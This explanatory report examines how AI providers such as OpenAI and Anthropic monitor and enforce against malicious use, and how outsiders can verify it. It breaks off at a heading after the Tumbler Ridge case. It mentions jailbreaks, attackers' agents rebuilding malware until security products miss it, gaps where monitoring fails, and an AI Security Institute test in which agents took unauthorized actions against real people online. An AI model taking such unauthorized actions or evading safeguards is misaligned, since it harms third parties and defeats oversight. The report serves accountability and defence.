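# Independent verification of how AI providers detect and stop malicious use

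## How do AI providers detect and stop malicious use?

An AI provider, in this context, is any company that runs a model as an online service, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. Providers can therefore see what users do with their models, though they may choose not to keep records of it. They forbid customers to use the models for crime, violence, espionage or weapons. They also carry out malicious-use monitoring, using software and staff to find people who break these rules. Enforcement is the provider's response, which can include blocking a reply, warning the user, restricting or banning the account, keeping a banned user from returning, or reporting the person to the authorities.

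Malicious use has become more dangerous as models have become more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without anyone guiding the individual steps. OpenAI trains that model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs automated checks on live use and separately looks for offenders afterwards. Nearly everything the public knows about such safeguards, including how they work together, comes from the providers.

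### One account, step by step

A fraudster could open an ordinary chatbot account and use it to write letters from a fake law firm. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covered actual ChatGPT accounts whose operators posed as law firms, a dating agency and US officials.

The process starts with the provider's usage policy, which defines what counts as a violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) summarizes the company's rules, which cover threats, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity and attempts to get around its safeguards. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic has outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety try difficult prompts on its models to find where its policy falls short. Every large provider prohibits fraud, so the rules cover the example account. If no rule covers a harmful use, the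 process excludes it before any software runs.

Providers next check the live exchange, mainly with classifiers, which are programs that score a message, conversation or account for likely misuse and flag it if the score exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic runs several versions of Claude as classifiers at once, each checking for one kind of harm during the conversation. OpenAI combines classifiers with blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal material. For its image generator, OpenAI checks the user's text and pictures before generation and the finished image afterwards, and can block at either stage.

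Systems for detecting harmful content differ mostly in how much work they take to build and how much computing power they take to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes several designs in its report on safeguards. A developer can ask a general language model whether content is harmful, which is easy to set up but slow and takes a lot of computing power at scale. It can train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but less computing power to run. Or it can use a probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's internal calculations instead of its text. Probes need little computing power, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model, and they may do worse in real use, where cases are more varied.

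Whatever its design, the classifier outputs a score, and the provider attaches an action to that score. The provider may let the reply through or block it. Anthropic can also "steer" the response by adding instructions that the user does not see, so that Claude answers a suspected spammer differently. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for business customers whose conversations it has agreed not to store. The fraudster may well get past this step, because one polite letter from a law firm looks like ordinary office work.

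Some misuse is apparent only across many conversations, as when an account writes fifty similar letters to fifty strangers, so providers also analyze an account's conversations together after they happen. In Anthropic's method, called hierarchical summarization, software summarizes each interaction, then analyzes the summaries together for signs that appear only in aggregate. The company applies it to possible cyber misuse and to Claude's ability to operate a computer. This analysis depends on how long the provider stores the text. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day period for Anthropic's most capable models, with longer storage for flagged material, so the analysis could miss a pattern that takes three months to form.

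A case can also start with a report from outside the company. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a page on content moderation last updated in July 2026, invites reports from users and others. A victim of the fake law firm might send one.

Human reviewers then examine what has been flagged. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behavior, then decide whether the user has broken the rules, the case needs a closer look, or it can be dismissed or given low priority. To prevent snooping, reviewers see little else. OpenAI says that in its child-safety work, experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers see conversations that it holds under the 30-day rule, and it records each access in a log that they cannot alter. The log is good evidence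 of who opened a file, but it does not necessarily show whether the reviewer judged the file correctly.

Human review can fail to stop malicious use, for example when a reviewer mistakes fraud for legitimate legal work or a low-priority flag waits a long time. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that human review is slow and hard to scale, but considers people better than automated systems at judging ambiguous cases. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes staff who regularly audit the company's classifiers and decide cases where automated rules give no clear answer.

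A few cases go to a threat intelligence team. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators pick up a lead from detection tools, colleagues, outside partners or public sources, reconstruct what the user was doing, identify the person or group where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve the classifiers and may share them with governments or the public. They also search for misuse that has not been flagged, by looking for unusual spikes in activity and following hacker forums. Providers publish accounts of some cases in threat reports. The team focuses on the most severe misuse, so it would probably not investigate one person with a fake letterhead.

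The fraudster's penalty would depend on whether OpenAI considers the offense bannable. OpenAI tells individual users that it typically warns them or blocks the reply, and that it bans accounts for egregious behavior in "a very limited set of circumstances". Users who are only warned keep their accounts. OpenAI's statement on violence is stricter, with zero tolerance and immediate loss of access once the company finds a bannable offense. The two statements can both be true, depending on which offenses are bannable. The factors OpenAI lists include severity, legal requirements and earlier violations.

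A banned user can open another account, so OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, and Anthropic has defenses against fraudulent sign-ups. Neither company gives a success rate when describing these measures. If a banned user returns unrecognized, the provider has to detect the misuse again, with no history of violations to raise suspicion.

Users who lose access can appeal to OpenAI, which reviews the decision and restores access if it finds a mistake. Appeals are useful evidence about users who were wrongly punished, although some of them won't appeal. They don't reveal offenders the system missed, because those users have no decision to appeal.

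The last possible step is referral, a provider's decision to report a user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. OpenAI sends a limited subset of cases to a more detailed investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. A fraud case would normally not meet this threshold. By contrast, US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

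### What a classifier's numbers mean

Four terms help describe how well a classifier works. Prevalence is the share of accounts, or of use, that is malicious. Recall is the share of malicious accounts that monitoring catches, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are actually malicious. The threshold is the score above which the classifier raises a flag, and the provider can change it.

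A hypothetical provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, a prevalence of 0.1%. Its classifier can run at two thresholds. At the low threshold, it flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. At the high threshold, it flags 60% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones.

| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 900 | 600 |
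| Malicious accounts missed | 100 | 400 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 37.5% |

An error rate of 1% sounds small. But 1% of 999,000 innocent accounts is 9,990, eleven times the number of offenders caught, and so about 92 of every 100 flags are false. The reason is the rarity of offenders, more than any defect of the classifier. If 10% of the accounts were malicious, the same program at the same setting would flag 90,000 offenders and 9,000 innocent users, and its precision would be 91%. The general relation is:

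precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

where the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts that the classifier flags.

A precision figure therefore means little without the share of accounts that are malicious in the data used to measure it. A developer who tests this classifier on a collection in which half the accounts are malicious will measure a precision of about 99%. In service, where one account in a thousand is malicious, the classifier's precision is 8.3%.

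The table also shows that raising the threshold spares 8,991 innocent users a flag but lets 300 more offenders through. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. To do that, the provider needs a better classifier or more information about each account. At the low threshold, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 10,890 flags would need 1,815 hours, roughly a year of one person's time, and would spend most of it clearing innocent users.

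The Frontier Model Forum describes the tension between recall and precision as inherent, and notes that systems with high recall often reject harmless requests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned customers that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no evident link to security. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitoring considers more context. This is a sensible use of extra information, but it relies heavily on the rating.

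A provider can observe flags directly and can estimate precision by having people check a sample of them. Its records don't identify the 100 or 400 missed accounts, and the true prevalence is also unknown, so recall is by far the hardest of the four quantities in the table to establish.

### Testing a part and verifying the whole

Public discussion often conflates testing whether a model refuses malicious requests, testing whether a classifier flags them, and verifying that monitoring and enforcement work in daily operation.

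Refusal tests measure only how a model responds. On a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get a model past its training), OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't measure what happens to the account of someone who sends such requests all week. The account could stay open even if the model refuses every request.

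Developers test whether a classifier flags what it should by running prepared examples through it and measuring its precision and recall, or by paying people to attack it. The Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content and held up against general-purpose jailbreaks through thousands of hours of such attacks. This result, too, covers only one component under test conditions.

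Daily operation covers everything that happens around the component, including whether the classifier ran on all the traffic it was meant to cover, whether anyone read the flags, whether bans took effect, and whether banned users came back. Auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if run as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether the company ran it that way over a period. At the invented provider's low threshold, the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 offenders. If reviewers reach 80% of those flags in time, 720 cases remain. If they judge 90% of these correctly, the provider bans 648 accounts. If a quarter of the banned users return unnoticed, 486 offenders stay off the service. The provider could then truthfully report 90% recall for the classifier even though the whole system stops fewer than half of the offenders.

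The terms for outside checks are not fully settled, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers workable definitions. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that run them. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, activities, technology and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. For the leading AI developers, Brundage and colleagues want third-party audits that include both verification and evaluation and are based on deep access to non-public information.

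On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were beginning to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Such evaluations can reveal a good deal about how a system performs, but they count as verification when an assessor checks a particular statement against the records, such as the statement that OpenAI closes a banned user's other accounts.

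### What a provider cannot see

All of this requires the provider to observe the misuse, which it cannot do with a downloadable model. Anyone can copy the files and run the model on their own hardware, so no conversation passes through the developer's systems. Brundage and colleagues largely exclude such models from their audit scheme because the access problems and safeguards are different.

Hosted models also have blind spots, the most important of which is created by zero data retention, an option that providers have sold as a feature. Under this arrangement, the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for it because they hold other people's confidential information. It is available only to business customers. Anthropic limits it to eligible programming interfaces and to Claude Code, its coding tool, on certain plans,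 and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's version never applied to consumer plans. Live classifiers still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems OpenAI had built for these customers evaluated each interaction separately. There was no stored history to search for patterns.

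Serious misuse is harder to detect when providers don't store data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires storing data long enough for software to compare activity across time and accounts. For this reason, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, even from customers who had zero data retention for the others. Many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to accommodate.

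Both companies have since designed a compromise in which automated systems analyze stored conversations that the provider's staff cannot read. The designs differ in who acts on the alerts. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which reached public beta in November 2026, keeps the text in cloud storage that the customer controls and sends alerts to the customer's own security team. Pogorelec reports that the case files contain neither prompts nor responses. OpenAI previewed its Private Safety Processing in August 2026 and planned to start rolling it out in September. Under this system, OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity and can decide on enforcement, while the customer keeps the content and may choose to share it. However, OpenAI retains flagged images of apparent child abuse for review.

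The privacy gain is considerable, but the results become much harder to check. A verifier who visited OpenAI could count the alerts but could not judge from OpenAI's files whether they were right. Under Anthropic's design, each customer's security team decides how to act on alerts, following its own procedures.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude to their own customers, which can change who holds the evidence of misuse. According to Anthropic, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google keeps the conversations that the 30-day rule covers. For Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, the cloud company also operates the safeguards, so it monitors for misuse instead of Anthropic, which made the model and wrote the usage policy.

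A similar problem arises when a business builds its own application on a provider's model, because thousands of people may then use the model through a single business account. Anthropic invites these businesses, but does not require them, to send a scrambled identifier for each end user, which helps it pinpoint violations. Without the identifier, the provider may know that someone is using the account to draft fraudulent letters but be unable to tell which person it is. It can then only press the business to act or restrict everyone who uses the account.

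Finally, an operation may extend beyond any one company's service. Reuters noted that the accounts in OpenAI's February 2026 report used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts. OpenAI could see a message being drafted but would have needed outside information to learn whether anyone received it or lost money. If the same people also use a competitor's model, each provider sees only part of the activity, and that part may look harmless. Anthropic tries to fill this gap by comparing its internal data with industry reporting and other external sources. Even a perfect record of one provider's enforcement would therefore not show how much of an operation a ban had stopped.

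## What can outsiders check today?

Outsiders can read what providers publish about their own enforcement, as well as the results of tests and ratings by governments, research groups and nonprofits. Neither source yet gives the share of malicious users that any provider catches.

### Threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas of harm: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

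The case studies are detailed. One describes an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognized it. Anthropic counted more than 20 target organizations, most in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack more organizations.

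These cases are good evidence that Anthropic's investigators can unravel complicated operations, but they give little indication of how many operations escape them. Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also disrupted the activity in every case, so readers see only successes.

The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's finding that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to the safeguards that limit what these models will do in cyber operations, and these may well have kept attackers away. But the report would look the same if Anthropic's monitoring had missed some misuse of Fable. Attackers also had less time to try. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, Fable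 5 reached the public only in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days.

OpenAI has published threat reports for longer. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the company's February report, draws on two years of this work and again presents selected case studies, including one about a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's AI model. OpenAI publishes the cases to help the industry and the wider public recognize similar threats, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for publishing its own. The reports probably serve that purpose well, but they aren't meant to measure how well the monitoring works. A report could help readers recognize threats even if it left out nine in ten operations.

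Outsiders also need to know whether the cases happened as described. Critics raised this issue about Anthropic's November 2025 report on a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, in which the attackers had Claude do much of the work autonomously. They objected that the report lacked indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as server addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files. Defenders can search their own logs for these traces to check for the same attacker. Without them, readers had little evidence besides Anthropic's word.

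The September 2026 report gives outsiders more to check. Its account of the Russian operation has a section for indicators of compromise and names the malware. It also describes how the attackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, a method that Microsoft's threat intelligence unit had described in a July 2026 report. Matching accounts from two companies that observed the same activity from different positions are fairly strong evidence that the operation was real. Outsiders still can't tell from them how quickly Anthropic noticed the operation, or how many similar ones it has yet to notice.

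### Bans and appeals

Published counts cover every account the provider acted on, rather than only selected cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (updated July 2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no equivalent figure.

Anthropic's earlier totals appear in its *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 edition of the same page. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, quotes the number of appeals for late 2025.

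| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic may have faced more malicious users, detected them better, or blocked a wave of automated sign-ups. The total doesn't show which, partly because it also includes bans for breaching Anthropic's consumer or commercial terms and for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The page doesn't divide the bans by reason, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts were involved in fraud, weapons or espionage.

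Anthropic has also changed how it describes the count. In August 2025 it mentioned only users who had violated its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it had added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. It may have started counting more kinds of ban, or only described the same count more fully. The new wording already accompanied the 1.45 million figure, so it doesn't explain the jump that followed.

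Even a count restricted to malicious accounts would not measure success. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 of the 2,000 malicious accounts on its service in one year, and 1,500 of 5,000 in the next. The published number rises by half, but the share caught (the recall) falls from 50% to 30%. Bans can also fall because a service catches criminals so reliably that they stop using it. Repeat offenders distort the number too, since one person who opens twenty accounts in turn can add twenty bans. To calculate recall from a ban count, an outsider would need to know how many malicious accounts there were, which even the provider doesn't know.

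Appeals data come closer to measuring how often bans are wrong. Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024 (4.2% of those appealed), 1,700 in the second half of 2025 (3.3%), and 42,000 in the first half of 2026 (10.6%). The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between the last two periods, while the number of bans rose sharply. Anthropic may have begun to ban people on weaker evidence, but more lenient reviewers would produce the same figures.

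Appeals data suggest that Anthropic wrongly banned between about 42,000 and 1.2 million users in the first half of 2026. The lower figure, 0.4% of all bans, assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and won. The upper figure assumes that users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people recheck a random sample of bans and publishing the result.

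### Reports to and from the authorities

Providers also publish how many reports of suspected child sexual abuse they send to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597. Anthropic sent 15,079, including 12,614 from hash-matching, 2,018 from a classifier for new material, and 193 about matters such as grooming or trafficking. These three groups add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of Anthropic's total, and the page does not explain the difference. The gap is small and may have an innocent cause, but outsiders have no records they can use to check.

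OpenAI's child exploitation reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. OpenAI explains in its child-safety report for early 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports, so these figures are not numbers of offenders. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services also differ in size and in what people upload to them, so OpenAI's larger total does not show that it is better at finding offenders or that it has more of them per user.

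Child-abuse material is also unusually easy to detect. Most of Anthropic's reports concern files that someone had already identified as illegal, so the software only had to recognize them. No comparable library of known examples exists for a fraudster's letters or a spy's programming requests, so a provider could be very good at detecting child-abuse material but bad at detecting fraud or espionage.

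Governments also ask providers for data about users. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content data, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months, it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and 1 of 10 emergency requests. Anthropic publishes similar reports and says it normally notifies the users concerned.

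These figures show that the police increasingly regard ChatGPT accounts as a source of evidence. They do not include referrals, and the only referrals counted on OpenAI's transparency page are child-abuse reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often OpenAI judges that a conversation reveals an imminent risk of violence, or how often that judgment is correct.

Outsiders can also read the reports that online services must regularly publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. These explain how the services moderate content, including their use of automated tools and human moderators. OpenAI publishes one every year. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai to which the Act applies. Its overview describes, among other things, how Anthropic and its search supplier block illegal web addresses, which is a small part of what the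 threat intelligence team does.

### What other providers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about misuse than most of their competitors. In a November 2025 comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute credited both with regular reports on misuse. It listed only one for Google, a January 2025 study of how scammers and state-backed groups had tried to misuse Gemini. Meta published quarterly reports on influence operations and other abuse of its social networks, but none about its most advanced AI models. xAI had said that it aimed for public transparency about risk, but not whether it would report misuse.

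The comparison is a year old, so some of these companies may have published more since. It also leaves out Microsoft, which sells access to AI models and runs one of the security industry's large threat intelligence operations. That operation's July 2026 report helped corroborate Anthropic's Russian case. But reports on attackers in general don't replace reports on the misuse of a company's own models, and Meta's reports on its social networks have the same limitation.

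AI companies share some information with each other that they don't publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. Such sharing could help a provider recognize a criminal whom a competitor has already banned, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

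### Government tests of safeguards

The best outside evidence on whether safeguards can resist attack comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its specialists try to get past the protections of leading models and tell the developers what they find. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which both take part voluntarily. The work was under way by September 2025. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that also includes safeguard testing.

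The institute published its broadest findings in its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The report draws on two years of testing and finds that safeguards are improving, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that the testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, and that protection varied between companies. The testers looked in particular for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to ignore its safety rules across many kinds of request.

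This is important evidence from people the companies do not employ. But like the companies' own refusal tests, it concerns whether an attacker can get a harmful answer. Jailbreak tests usually stop at that point, before monitoring would begin. Testers who work by agreement with a provider may even use accounts the provider has exempted from bans.

The US government's AI institute and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. The British institute lists it as a pre-deployment test. Such tests take place before the public can use the model, so there are no malicious customers to detect. Canada's AI safety institute is a partial exception to the general focus on models, because it has had access to OpenAI's protocols.

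Many government tests measure what a model is capable of, and for these the testers often switch the safeguards off, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network learns little if the model refuses to try. Results obtained this way don't show whether monitoring works. For example, the AI Security Institute disclosed an incident from its own cyber testing, in which it had run one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organizations on the live internet without authorization. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was running with its cyber classifiers disabled, so the test doesn't show whether they would have stopped it.

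### A precedent for deep access

To check monitoring as it runs, an outsider would have to work inside the company for some time and see its internal records. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has done this at Anthropic to study a different subject, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

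Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a review whose arrangements matter more here than its result. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

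Anthropic also let METR compare a public document with the confidential version behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a report that Anthropic published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but said publicly that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So an outside group can spend months inside a leading AI company, see evidence that the public cannot, and publish a view that differs from the company's.

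Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly how much of it rests on hidden material, but they have to rely on METR's judgment because they cannot follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

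An assessment of malicious-use monitoring would also face heavy redaction, but for a different reason. Criminals could exploit the most informative evidence, including classifier thresholds, investigators' methods and examples of undetected misuse. Some of this evidence would also contain users' conversations. Heavy redaction is not inevitable, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

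METR did not examine how any of these companies detects malicious customers. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 include its monitoring systems, but they have just begun.

### Scores and grades

Other researchers have asked whether providers even promise to let outsiders check their safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. They rated each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

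One criterion is whether a third party verifies that a company's "deployment measures" are good enough. Stelling and colleagues use this term for safeguards against misuse, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs and monitoring of how people use it. They found such verification "almost fully absent". OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%, meaning that they addressed the matter partially and with limited information. Both left the outside check to their own discretion. Anthropic scored 10% for a general statement that it would seek outside input. Results on related criteria were similar.

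| What the framework should contain | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Third-party verification of safeguards against misuse | 25% (OpenAI, G42) |
| Proof that these safeguards meet their targets | 25% (six companies) |
| A measurable target, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate | 10% or less |
| Replication by outsiders of tests of the protective measures | 50% (Anthropic) |
| A promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% |

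The third row may matter most for a future verifier, because outsiders have nothing definite to check safeguards against if the company has never named a target for them. The last row is directly relevant to METR's experience, since none of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators write and publish their reports without suppression. Promises of an outside audit were more common but narrower. For example, Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

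These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework had led people to expect. They acknowledge that, without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell which companies do more and which do less. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that outside reviews of safety documentation show how a safeguard is designed to work but little about how it performs in operation. The scores also call for caution because SaferAI helped G42 write the framework it later scored, and because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring had closed.

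The *AI Safety Index* is more recent and covers more than one type of document. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. No company scored above C+ overall. The panel found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. At least one reviewer remarked that Anthropic had "no independent audit" and Google DeepMind "no formal audit". The Index also notes that some outside testers accept compensation from the developer, which limits their independence.

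The panel was discussing model evaluations, which are easier to review than monitoring because they involve no customer conversations. If companies have not arranged independent review of their evaluations, they are unlikely to have arranged it for monitoring. None of the Index's 37 indicators directly measures how well a company finds malicious accounts or keeps banned users out. The Index does credit OpenAI for publishing regular reports on the operations it has disrupted, but that credit does not depend on how successful OpenAI is at stopping misuse. Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

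### Reporting a failure

An outsider who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards has some places to report it. The leading companies run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and Meta's cover catastrophic risks. Companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give users, businesses and other third parties a clear channel for reporting serious incidents. They must then inform the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

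Monitoring failures are hard to report through any of these channels. In ordinary computer security, someone who discovers a flaw describes it privately to the maker, who can reproduce it, fix it and confirm that the fix works. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a study of how far this practice can apply to AI safeguards. This kind of reporting suits jailbreaks fairly well because the finder can give the company a prompt to try. Someone who suspects that monitoring has failed usually has much less to share. For example, a researcher who sends harmful requests for a month and keeps the account can't tell from outside whether the classifiers missed the requests, a reviewer recognized them as a test, or the flag is still waiting in a queue.

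The researcher would also risk losing the account if the monitoring detected the test. OpenAI's rules forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and a realistic test would have to make such attempts. Anyone who wants to run these tests on a useful scale therefore needs the provider's permission and a way to keep the monitoring staff from knowing which accounts are tests.

Employees can better tell when monitoring is failing, since they can see unread flags and banned users who have returned. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The reviewers judged that OpenAI's treatment of people who raised concerns was inconsistent with its policy.

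## What did the Tumbler Ridge case reveal?

The best documented case of enforcement by an AI provider came to light after a mass shooting. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home and six people at her former school, five of them children, then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed alerting the police, but the company did not contact them.

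### The first account and the second

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account.

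In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company made no referral because, from what it could see in June 2025, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O'Leary, 2026). The Decoder quotes a spokesperson who had earlier described that threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

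O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement among the staff. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but summaries of its article differ on who made the decision. The Decoder says management did, while Fortune (2026) says the employees did. The government of British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's evidence.

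It matters who decided against a referral. If the reviewers applied the threshold and found that the case didn't meet it, any fault lies mainly in the threshold. If they thought the case warranted a referral and executives overruled them, OpenAI would also have to explain what authority the reviewers had, and a better threshold alone might not have changed the outcome.

After the ban, the user went on to use ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it did not catch her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. OpenAI therefore learned of this failure from outside the company. Most banned users who return will never be named in the news, so the case does not show how many others the system has missed.

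### What worked and what failed

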